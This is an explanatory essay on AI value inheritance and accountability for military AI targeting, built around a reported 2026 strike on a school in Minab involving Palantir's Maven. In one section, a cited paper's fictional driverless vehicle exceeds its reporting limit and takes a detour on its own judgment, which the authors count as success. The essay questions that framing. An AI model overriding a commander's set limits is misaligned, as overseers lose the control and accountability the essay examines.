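# Whether AI systems take on their makers' values, and who is accountable when armed forces use them

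## How AI systems are built, how armed forces use them, and what accountability means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, rank them and choose weapons, and some of their weapons can attack without a further human order. Commercial firms build much of this software. People often say that an AI system reflects the outlook of its maker, meaning the organisation that designs and trains it and the staff who choose its data and write its rules. If that is true, it is relevant to accountability, which covers who must explain a wrongful death to those entitled to ask and who faces the consequences.

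On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report that relies on unnamed officials from an unpublished Pentagon investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and American intelligence still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The listing went into Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, and the site came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US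 Central Command, whose account appears in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Blame could fall on the commanders, the firms that built the software, the state that ordered the campaign or, on some views, the system itself. Others hold that several of them share the blame, or that it falls on no one.

### How a maker shapes a language model

Much of the argument concerns language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. One example is Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as a stack of layers, each of which inherits something from the one beneath it.

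Data is the lowest layer that the maker controls. The maker gathers a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and decides what to leave out. A filter can remove more than its designers intended. The filter for C4, a large collection of web text, was meant to exclude harmful content, but Murray-Rust and colleagues report that it also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. Other makers deliberately choose data that reflects a viewpoint. Te Hiku Media, for example, builds Māori language models on text that the Māori community governs.

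The first stage of training turns this text into a model, before anyone marks any answer as good or bad. Software cuts the text into small units, and for each position the model gives every possible next unit a probability. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the unit that came next, so a confident mistake is penalized far more than a hesitant one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the penalty slightly smaller. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model continues a text much as its sources would have.

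In post-training, a later stage, the maker trains the model to give the kinds of answers the maker prefers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores each new answer, and the language model is then adjusted to produce answers that score well. The weights therefore reflect both the raters' preferences and the instructions the maker gave the raters. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention raters in Kenya paid a dollar an hour, and cite research in which the raters' social position affected the resulting model.

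Some makers also write a constitution, a document that states the values and behavior they train a model to adopt. A model can do part of the raters' work by grading draft answers against the written principles, and these grades guide the training. A constitution records what the maker intended, but Murray-Rust and colleagues note that models commonly fail to follow their constitutions.

Once the model is in use, it also receives standing instructions called the system prompt. This text precedes every conversation and sets the model's role, its tone and what it should avoid. It does not change the model's weights, and a firm can rewrite it in an afternoon. The company that builds a product on the model often writes the system prompt, and most platforms keep the wording secret.

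The usage policy is a set of contract terms about what a customer may do with the model, and signing it doesn't change the model's weights. A model may therefore be capable of a task that the contract forbids, or refuse a task that the contract allows because post-training taught it to refuse. A ban on some military use is evidence of what the maker wanted, but not of how the model would rank a list of targets. The maker can enforce the policy by cutting off access or going to court, but it must first learn of the breach.

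### Three meanings of "the system inherits its maker's values"

Here, a system's "values" are its stable tendencies to favour some outcomes or judgements over others. The term does not imply that the system feels or believes anything. "Inheritance" means that a maker's priorities or outlook pass into the system, intentionally or not.

Suppose that a model receives an old database entry that lists a site as military and a newer photograph that shows a playground, and that its answers usually follow the database. The maker may have wanted this and told its raters to reward answers that defer to official records. Or the maker may have caused it unintentionally, because the raters preferred firm answers to hesitant ones and nobody checked how that affected cases with conflicting evidence. The model may also merely resemble its maker without, strictly speaking, having taken anything from it. The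 company's engineers trust official records, but so do most of the people who wrote the training text, and a quite different company would have produced the same model.

Blame differs in each case. A maker that intended the tendency is responsible for it, as for any other design decision. If the tendency was unintended, the maker's blame depends on whether a competent maker would have looked for it. The raters are hardly at fault, since they had no idea that their preferences would affect the answers given in a military headquarters. If the tendency only resembles the maker's outlook, that outlook did not cause it. The company can still be criticized for selling the model for a job on which it had never tested it, but that is a failure of care, regardless of whose values the model carries.

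A survey that finds a model's answers close to the views of its maker's staff cannot show which of the three histories above is correct, because the result fits all of them. Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish the position of a system's creators, the behaviour the creators intend, and the behaviour the system shows in use, and they treat the first two as causes of the third. The maker's documents and instructions to raters would help establish intent. Comparing the model before and after post-training would also help, because it shows at what stage the tendency appeared.

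Bias is a narrower idea than values. It is a systematic lean in a system's outputs that its task does not justify. Murray-Rust and colleagues object that people use the word without naming the standard the system is supposed to deviate from. For military systems, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper by Blanchard and Bruun for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, suggests a standard of fairness. They say bias might mean skewed performance that leads a system to behave in unjustifiably different ways depending on social characteristics such as race, gender and class. They trace it to society, to how data is processed and algorithms are developed, and to how people use the system. A maker directly controls only the data processing and algorithm development.

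### Three military uses

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Phalanx gun, which many warships carry against incoming missiles, can work this way. People decide beforehand when and where to switch the weapon on. Many newer weapons automate only part of the process. Aero Center, for example, builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine. Its director, Ihor Matviyuk, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Matviyuk has no inside knowledge of the Minab strike, but he thinks the missiles there almost certainly just flew to the coordinates they had received.

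If he is right, software mattered earlier at Minab, in the choice of the target. A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or summarises options, such as targets, for a human who decides. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts Maven in this class, citing senior American officials who said that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026), which studies decisions to go to war rather than the choice of targets, places detecting vehicles in an image at the low end of the range of such tools, searching for patterns in enemy movements in the middle, and recommending courses of action at the top. The higher the task, the more of the reasoning the software completes before a human sees anything. Speed adds to this effect. Staff used to need hours to prepare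 a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg, whose account the Los Angeles Times carried.

The third use is the general language model inside military software. Its maker trained it for a broad public, to do tasks such as drafting letters, writing code and summarising reports, and another firm then connected it to intelligence data. Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven differ. Military Times describes it as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes, whereas The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. The difference matters for the maker because ranking targets involves judging what is worth destroying. The question of whether AI systems take on their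 makers' values is also most pressing for this use, because any tendencies the model brings to a headquarters come from training for other purposes.

### The people in the chain

Many people are involved between the writing of the training text and the firing of a missile. The first are the people who wrote the text, most of whom never knew that a model would learn from it. Next, on the maker's side, are the data labellers and raters, the engineers who design the training, the staff who write the constitution and the usage policy, and the executives who agree to sell to an armed force.

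The integrators come next in the chain. They are the firms or units that build a maker's model into a larger military system. Müller and colleagues write that they include project managers, lawyers, systems engineers, security specialists and user-interface experts, and that nobody notices them as long as they do their job well. Developers often know little about military affairs and users often have little technical training, so integrators have the hard job of understanding both fields. They also tend to rank below the users, who can overrule or dismiss them, and Müller and colleagues warn that this can keep them from speaking up about a fault. Palantir holds two places in the chain, as the maker of Maven and as the integrator of the language model inside it. It also employs former senior military officials, some of whom work at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software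 running.

Operators are the people who use a system or act on its output. American doctrine divides the work on a target among intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (the staff who prepare targets for attack), lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. The military calls the whole sequence the kill chain. The head of the regional command, the defence secretary and the president rarely review individual targets, but they set the conditions under which their subordinates do. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site, according to the officials in Bloomberg's report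 in the Los Angeles Times, though it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

### Responsibility, accountability and the conditions for blame

"Responsible" has several meanings, and disputes about military AI often shift between them. Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it contributed to it, so even a storm or a line in a database can be causally responsible. According to Just Security, the preliminary American inquiry attributed the Minab strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. That finding makes the coding a cause of the strike but doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. A person, or perhaps an organisation, is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it.

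Legal responsibility depends on rules and can fall on a state as well as a person. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a second strike the same day. The mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target in the strike on the school, and that this failure went beyond negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding but could later be used in international courts.

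Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. A person can be accountable without being personally guilty, as when a commander has to answer for a subordinate's mistake. The duty can also go unmet for a long time. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives and 46 in the Senate asked the Pentagon about the strike. Cooper promised Congress transparency in May. In late September, the Los Angeles Times published a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, and that the United States had neither released it nor publicly accepted responsibility.

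Philosophers usually set three conditions for moral blame. The person must have helped cause the outcome, by act or omission. They must have known what would happen or been able to foresee it. They must also have had control, meaning that they could have acted otherwise and that doing so would have changed the outcome, or at least made a better one more likely.

Palantir's defence addresses the first of these. According to Bloomberg's report in the Los Angeles Times, a spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. But some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale information. The omission looks like theirs if nobody had given them grounds to expect this, but if the maker or the integrator had encouraged the expectation, it is partly responsible.

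The reports seem to conflict on what people knew before the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that people who reviewed the target with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the target-development platform carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for expediency. Both accounts can be true. A reviewer may have had no reason to suspect this building, while an official who ignored the warnings could foresee that some of the targets would be wrong without knowing which. Such general foresight is often enough for blame, and it is the most that a maker far from the battlefield is likely to have.

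Proving that someone had control is harder than proving that they signed an order. An officer who has the authority to reject a target but only minutes to examine a long list has less control than their formal role suggests. Many writers therefore ask for meaningful human control, the requirement that a system's behaviour follow human reasons and be traceable to a human who understands it.

An intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the site at Minab as early as 2019 and logged them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. The analyst could not stop the strike, and the people who could may not have known about the changes. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in such cases, where a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be blamed for it. The Minab record gives some reason to doubt this, because whoever was in charge of the two unconnected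 systems may have had more control over the outcome than anyone who saw the target file.

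## The view that commanders and states answer, whatever the maker put in

On the oldest view, the people who use a weapon are accountable for what it does, along with the state that sent them. On this view, a targeting program is an instrument. If the maker's training led it to give too much weight to old records, users have to learn that fault and allow for it, as they would with a rifle that pulls to the left. Somebody in the armed force decided to go ahead knowing the day and the target, while the maker knew neither.

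Military authority strengthens the case, because commanders already answer for ammunition they did not make and soldiers they did not train. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability, wherever the tools came from. The view is also practical, because a family that has lost a child can name the commander and the state without first working out how a company chose its training data. The "any lawful use" term that the US Department of War wants in its contracts with makers fits this view, because it leaves the choice of uses to the armed force.

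### The start button and the moral gambit

A rifle's error varies little from shot to shot, so a soldier can measure it at a firing range. A weapon that learned from data may handle a thousand cases well and then fail on the next for reasons nobody foresaw. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it would be unfair to hold a commander responsible for what such a weapon did once it was running. Calderonio (2025) argues in *The Start Button Problem* that the commander can fairly be held responsible.

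Calderonio imagines a car factory that runs without people, except that someone has to press a button to start each cycle. One day a part is missing, so the robots adapt other parts and finish a car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio argues that the robots did not decide to do this. A program does nothing until something outside it starts it, and then it cannot refuse, whereas a person whose alarm clock rings can stay in bed. Whatever the program works out after that, including how to replace the missing part, is a way of carrying out the order and not an action of its own. The person who pressed the button therefore made the last decision that affected the result.

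He then considers Sparrow's commander, whose weapon has killed the wrong person. The commander had control, because they could have left the weapon switched off. They also had foresight, because anyone who activates a weapon that picks its own targets knows it may pick a wrong one.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because the commander could have prevented the death only by giving up everything else the weapon would have done that day. It may be fair to blame them for using the weapon at all, but it is harder to blame them for this death as if they had chosen it. Calderonio partly concedes this. He writes that when the factory improvises and someone gets hurt, putting the whole outcome on the person at the button "may be too much", because that person could neither foresee nor control it. He claims to narrow the responsibility gap, not to close it entirely. The argument also singles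 out the commander only because their decision came last. The maker who released the system and the official who bought it could have prevented the death too.

An autonomous weapon selects its target after a person launches it, whereas a decision-support system makes its recommendation before people decide. At Minab, people made their decisions after the software's recommendation, so they had a better chance to stop, if they had the time to use it, than someone who has already launched an autonomous weapon.

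In *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) argue that nobody can fully predict what an autonomous weapon will do, a problem Calderonio plays down. A person can therefore be responsible for its actions only by agreeing to be. In what they call a moral gambit, the commander accepts the blame in advance for whatever the weapon does, hoping it will work as intended. The acceptance has to be sincere, so that the commander treats a bad outcome as a judgement on their own character.

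The gambit would give victims' families someone to hold accountable and give the commander a strong reason to be careful. But Taddeo and Blanchard permit it only for non-lethal autonomous weapons. That limit is reasonable, because a commander can choose to risk their own reputation, while the people a weapon might kill by mistake would lose their lives and never agreed to the risk. The proposal therefore does not help the instrument view with wrongful deaths, where that view most needs help.

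### What the law asks of states and commanders

The state's responsibility is the easiest to establish in law. Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a text by the United Nations' International Law Commission that courts often rely on, the conduct of a state organ counts as the conduct of the state, and an armed force is such an organ. If a claimant shows that the armed force did the act and that the act broke one of the state's obligations, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, the state owes reparation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper on autonomous cyber weapons, points out that it makes no difference who or what inside the armed force carried out the act. A state cannot escape responsibility by pleading that a supplier's model was flawed.

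Malik and colleagues also warn against relying on Article 8, as writers often do. That article covers people who are not organs of the state but act under its control, and the International Court of Justice set a very strict test for such control in Nicaragua's case against the United States. Financing and equipping a force, and even selecting its targets, were not enough. No one has to prove that kind of control over an army's own software.

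State responsibility is a weaker form of accountability because someone must be entitled to demand an answer. Another state may bring a claim if a court has jurisdiction, but the country's own citizens learn nothing. According to Malik and colleagues, no legislature has reviewed a decision to authorise an autonomous cyber weapon before the weapon acted. They propose that governments notify an oversight committee within 72 hours of such a decision. They examined six committees, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, and found that at most one could lawfully receive the notice today. The statute that gives a committee access to secrets often also denies it information about particular current operations.

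Because a state cannot be imprisoned, prosecutors look for a person to charge. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians. The prosecutor must prove both the act and the mental element, which under Article 30 normally means intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to hit civilians, or known that this would happen in the ordinary course of events. An officer who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks lacks that intent and knowledge, even if the mistake was careless. A machine cannot form criminal intent. An autonomous weapon may therefore do something that would be a crime if a soldier did it knowingly, without anyone having committed a crime. Malik and colleagues add that because the authorisation and the attack happen at different times, a commander can deny knowing what the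 system went on to do.

Command responsibility seems to be the remedy because it makes commanders liable for crimes they failed to stop. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must show that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known about it, and that the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to report it for prosecution.

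Command responsibility fits badly when the subordinate is a machine. The machine had no intent, so there is no crime that the commander failed to stop. The commander may also get no warning, because a fast system can do the harm before it shows any sign of trouble. Afterwards, the commander can withdraw the machine from service but cannot punish it or hand it to a prosecutor.

A prosecutor might argue that a commander who had read the system's specifications should have known what it could do. Malik and colleagues think the leading precedent goes against this argument. In the Blaškić case, the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected negligence as a standard. It held that a superior must have had information that put him on notice of offences, and that knowing of some risk, however low, was not enough. Article 28 is broader for military commanders because it includes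 the words "should have known", so the argument remains open at the International Criminal Court. It would still be hard to make, because knowing that a system sometimes errs is very different from knowing that troops are about to commit a crime.

The doctrine can still apply to the people around a system. If staff committed a crime by ignoring warnings about old intelligence, a commander who knew and did nothing could be liable. However, the United States has never ratified the Rome Statute, so the International Criminal Court is unlikely to try its officers over Minab.

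### Naming an officer, or commanding the machine

Before anything goes wrong, an armed force can name the person who will be accountable for an AI system. Under the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), accountability "cannot be transferred to a technology". Each AI system has an Accountable Officer, who documents and accepts its risks and limits, decides how humans will control it, and makes sure users have the training they need. When the system moves from purchase into service, the Accountable Officer changes and the department records the handover. Officers may delegate their authority, but they stay accountable. Under such a rule, someone at the Pentagon would have documented and accepted Maven's known limits, and investigators could check whether stale records were among them.

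The department's examples of such officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, not field commanders. Other officials also remain accountable for their own contributions. So even a policy that treats AI as a tool places much of the accountability on the people who acquire and approve it.

Hepworth and colleagues want armed forces to stop asking for meaningful human control, which they understand as direct oversight by someone who can step in. They object that such oversight gives up the speed that armed forces want from autonomous systems, and that it fails when an enemy disrupts the communications link. They propose meaningful human command instead. It is based on mission command, a practice in which a superior states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves the method to subordinates, who in their version can be machines.

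Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional driverless vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report any change that would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message that does not get through, then takes the detour anyway, because the purpose of the mission is to save the soldier's life. The commander approves the detour afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, comparable to what a commander would expect from a human team.

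But if the soldier had died on the detour, a human driver who exceeded their orders could explain the choice, and a superior could excuse or punish them, whereas the vehicle would leave only a log. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always precedes the use of such a system, and they hold the military unit as a whole accountable, including its doctrine and training. That chain exists, but it shows only who helped to cause the outcome. An inquiry would still have to work out who in the unit had enough knowledge and control to deserve blame.

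Their own comparison also weakens the analogy, because mission command among humans depends on mutual trust, which they accept does not apply to machines. They reject a narrow version of meaningful human control. Under the broader version, which depends on human reasons and understanding, a clear order to a well-understood vehicle could count as control even if no one is watching a screen.

### Whether the person in charge can judge the advice

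All these proposals assume that the person held accountable had a real chance to judge the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gives reasons to doubt this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a situation they did not understand. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors.

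*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. The accidents happened partly because of failures in the automated system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Established practice in the organisation favoured the automatic settings, which an inquiry into the crews alone would have missed.

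The problem may grow as headquarters use fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If those 20 have to answer for all of the output, each answers for about a hundred times as much as a member of the earlier cell did.

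Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn tested for it with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomised whether the advice was right.

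Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. People who had done well during practice also changed their answers less often. Deference seems to be highest among people who know a little about AI, which is worrying if operators get only a short course. But some of the advice was right, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake. The participants also came from the general public.

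In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also gone to university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and civilians in 9 percent. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it and civilians 18.2 percent, according to the study's statistical model. If training explains the difference, it cuts the error rate by more than half, but cadets still follow about one wrong recommendation in twelve.

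Training may not explain the difference. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI tools were far more common. The cadets also did better in practice, getting 77 percent of answers right compared with the civilians' 52 percent, although the statistical model adjusts for this. And the cadets were students looking at pictures, with no superior pressing them to approve a long list. The experiment could not measure what operators do when a system gives no warning, which would be closer to Minab, where some staff had expected the software to flag stale information.

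People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In their experiment, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include people who had agreed with the advice from the start and so had nothing to change. The number of trials analyzed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

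The result most relevant to blame is that, across human and AI advisers, the cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. It is sensible to trust a tested adviser more, but the cadets could not check the description. In an armed force, such assurances come from the maker, the integrator or the office that bought the system. Kahn and colleagues also note that official procedures might call for staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with the senior officers responsible for the procedures, not with the operator who followed them.

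### Whether to field a system one cannot judge

Defenders of the instrument view can reply that a commander who cannot judge a system should not field it. A commander who fields it anyway is to blame for that decision, even if he could do little later. Similarly, courts convict a drunk driver despite his poor control of the car, because he chose to drive it.

The civil law of negligence works in a similar way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that a defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. It cites Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), in which workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. The boy won because a burn was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's unpredictability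 is part of the foreseeable risk of using it. The paper concludes that a responsible official could not authorise such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it.

Victims can win damages for negligence, but the Blaškić judgment shows how hard it is to hold a commander criminally liable for it. The reply is therefore a stronger argument for moral blame, compensation and dismissal than for a prison sentence.

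An officer who reviews targets at a headquarters seldom chooses the software, and refusing to use it may mean refusing to do the job. The reply therefore applies mainly to the procurement officials, senior commanders and ministers who decide to field it. Holding them accountable is fairer than blaming the nearest operator, and it keeps responsibility within the state.

Those officials, however, can judge a system only by what they can find out about it. They cannot read a model's tendencies from its weights, and they may never see the training data or the instructions to raters. They can and should run their own tests, but a test may miss a weakness that nobody thought to look for. If the maker knew of such a weakness and an official who asked about it got a false answer, the official has done what the reply demands, and someone at the maker has the most to explain.

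## The view that makers answer because their choices live on in the system

Some writers hold makers accountable for their design choices, as well as for plain faults such as lying to a customer about a known weakness. Designers decide in advance how a system will treat cases they never see, and their choices take effect each time someone uses it. If one of those choices leads to a wrongful death, the maker may have to answer for it even if it deceived no one.

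### From low bridges to autonomous weapons

The idea is older than language models. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) argued that people can judge machines and structures by the forms of power they create as well as by their efficiency. In its best-known example, the New York planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways so that buses could not pass, which kept out the poor and Black people who relied on buses. Once built, the bridges would keep buses out without anyone having to repeat the order. Later scholars have doubted this story, partly because rules already barred buses from the parkways.

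Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester is closer than Moses's bridges to the way makers develop AI. Researchers at the University of California designed the machine to make harvesting cheaper. It was profitable only on large farms, so many small growers gave up and many farm workers lost their jobs. In Winner's account, the researchers' idea of a good machine happened to suit the large growers, without any plot to favor them. The inheritance was unintended, unlike that of Moses's bridges, if the story about them is true. Winner was not writing about blame for particular deaths, and neither example shows that a designer deserves it.

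In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the philosopher Michael Robillard objects to Sparrow and others who describe an autonomous weapon as making genuine decisions for which it bears no responsibility. He finds this incoherent because he thinks the weapon is either an agent, which can deserve blame and may also have rights, or a human institution in physical form. In a shorter version, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he adds that it makes no moral difference whether a decision procedure is carried out by software or by workers in an office building.

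Suppose military clerks put a vehicle on a strike list if it matches five features in a manual. If a tractor matches and the strike kills its driver, an inquiry would look at the people who wrote the manual and the people who set the clerks to work. Replacing the clerks with a program would not change what either group had done. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) ties the decision even more closely to the maker, describing autonomous weapons as carrying out targeting decisions made by their programmers. Robillard divides the blame between those who design a weapon and those who field it, according to what each knew or should have known and how far each could have acted otherwise. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, he calls it a genuine accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure.

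The office comparison suits a program that follows written rules. A system that learns from data has no manual, so it is less obvious how its maker's decisions could persist in it.

### A position built up in layers

Murray-Rust and colleagues borrow the term "positionality" from feminist theories of knowledge, which hold that everyone sees the world from a particular position and should acknowledge it. They argue that a language model's text also comes from a particular position, shaped by a particular body of data, a particular group of raters, one company's specification and one customer's instructions. They reject the claims that a model can be neutral and that it represents everyone because it was trained on so much text.

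A later layer can hide an earlier one without removing it. For example, post-training may teach polite language to a model that learned from abusive web pages, but the earlier layer can still show in the model's output, which Murray-Rust and colleagues call a rupture. Users have prompted models to reproduce passages of their training text, and a model's usual persona can persist beneath one that a user has asked for. An integrator who instructs a model to act as a cautious targeting analyst may therefore leave the maker's choices in place.

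Murray-Rust and colleagues also say that people give models more credit than they deserve, partly because of the social influence of the companies that sell them. A maker that presents its model as neutral adds to this. West Point cadets deferred more to an adviser described as extensively tested, which suggests that such assurances could matter in a headquarters too.

These arguments don't justify blaming the maker alone. Murray-Rust and colleagues place accountability in the whole arrangement of people and software. They also cite research in which question framing explained about 90 percent of the variation in models' answers to a political orientation test. If targeting advice is as sensitive to framing, the integrator's wording could affect it more than the maker's training does.

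### The argument from inheritance to blame

These writers supply most of the material for an argument with three premises:

1. The maker chose the disposition, meaning the system's tendency to respond in a certain way to certain conditions.
2. The disposition produced the act.
3. The maker could foresee acts of that kind.

The conclusion is that the maker is at least partly to blame for the act.

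If a system inherited a disposition from its maker, that helps to show that the maker chose it, most clearly when the maker intended the system to have it. When the disposition was an unintended result of training, it is a stretch to say the maker chose it, because the maker chose only the training that produced it. Mere resemblance between the system and its maker doesn't support the claim that the maker chose the disposition.

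Inheritance also helps show that the system's tendency produced the act. If the system already had the tendency when the customer received it, the customer's instructions cannot be its only source. An investigator would still need to rerun the system on the same information and compare the result with that of a version without the tendency. If both versions recommend the same target, the tendency made no difference.

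Foresight needs separate proof, because a maker can pass on a tendency without knowing where it will lead. Suppose a company builds targeting software and trains it to give official database entries more weight than newer photographs. In the company's own trials, the software recommends several sites that the photographs show to be schools or clinics. The company sells it without a warning. The software recommends a school, the armed force bombs it, and later tests show that a version that gave photographs more weight would have left the school off the list. The argument for holding the company accountable succeeds here, because the company chose the tendency that produced the recommendation and its trials had already shown this kind of mistake.

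Now suppose that another company trains a model to have the same preference, but for a pensions office, where the official record should normally prevail over a picture that a claimant sends in. Years later, an armed force obtains a copy of the model and connects it to a target database without telling the company. The model ranks the same school highly for the same reason. The company chose the preference that produced the ranking, and the model inherited it as fully as before, but the argument fails because nobody at the company could reasonably have foreseen a bombing.

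Many real cases lie between these two, and much depends on how broadly one describes the "kind" of act. Every maker can foresee that its system will sometimes be wrong, which shows no fault, but none can foresee a strike on a particular school on a particular morning. A fair description names both the weakness and the task, such as relying on stale records when recommending targets. Even if a maker could foresee that kind of act, it is not to blame if it took reasonable care. Car makers know that people will die in their cars, and we blame them only when they hid a danger or could have made the cars safer at a reasonable cost.

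### Whether a programmer can commit a war crime

The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, not companies. Ahern (2015) argues in *International criminal law and autonomous weapons* that treating the programmer as the obvious person to try is too simple, because a whole team is likely to have programmed the weapon and another team to operate it.

Bo (2024), in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, tries to identify the risks for which a programmer could be liable. She starts with the usual test of causation, which is whether the harm would have happened without the accused person's conduct. That test is too broad here because it covers almost everyone who worked on the weapon. Bo therefore also requires that the programmer was able to understand and foresee the risk, and that preventing it was part of their job.

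On this approach, a programmer could be liable for an inadequate method of recognising targets. Bo would generally not hold them liable for labels that someone else got wrong, a jammed communications link, or an enemy's change of tactics that was hard to foresee. They could be liable for a hacked weapon if they could have foreseen the attack and protected the weapon against it. For self-driving cars, Bo also excludes the design of the driver's display from the programmer's duties. Dividing duties this way protects individuals from blame for their colleagues' mistakes, but it may also leave no individual liable when each part works as its designer intended and the parts fit together badly.

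Bo assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about weaknesses in data to have a legal duty to prevent them. This assumption is doubtful for outdated records. After Minab, CNN reported on warnings about old intelligence. Whoever wrote those warnings had foreseen the danger, although they could also point to them as a precaution.

Timing is another obstacle. Under the Rome Statute, a war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, but a programmer may have finished work years before the war began. Bo replies that programmers may write or update software during the war, and that their control continues as their decisions take effect on the battlefield. The point about updates is stronger, because it is a stretch to say that a programmer who has left the company and can no longer change the software still has control. But Palantir staff work at Central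 Command's headquarters to keep Maven running, and they could correct a fault during a war.

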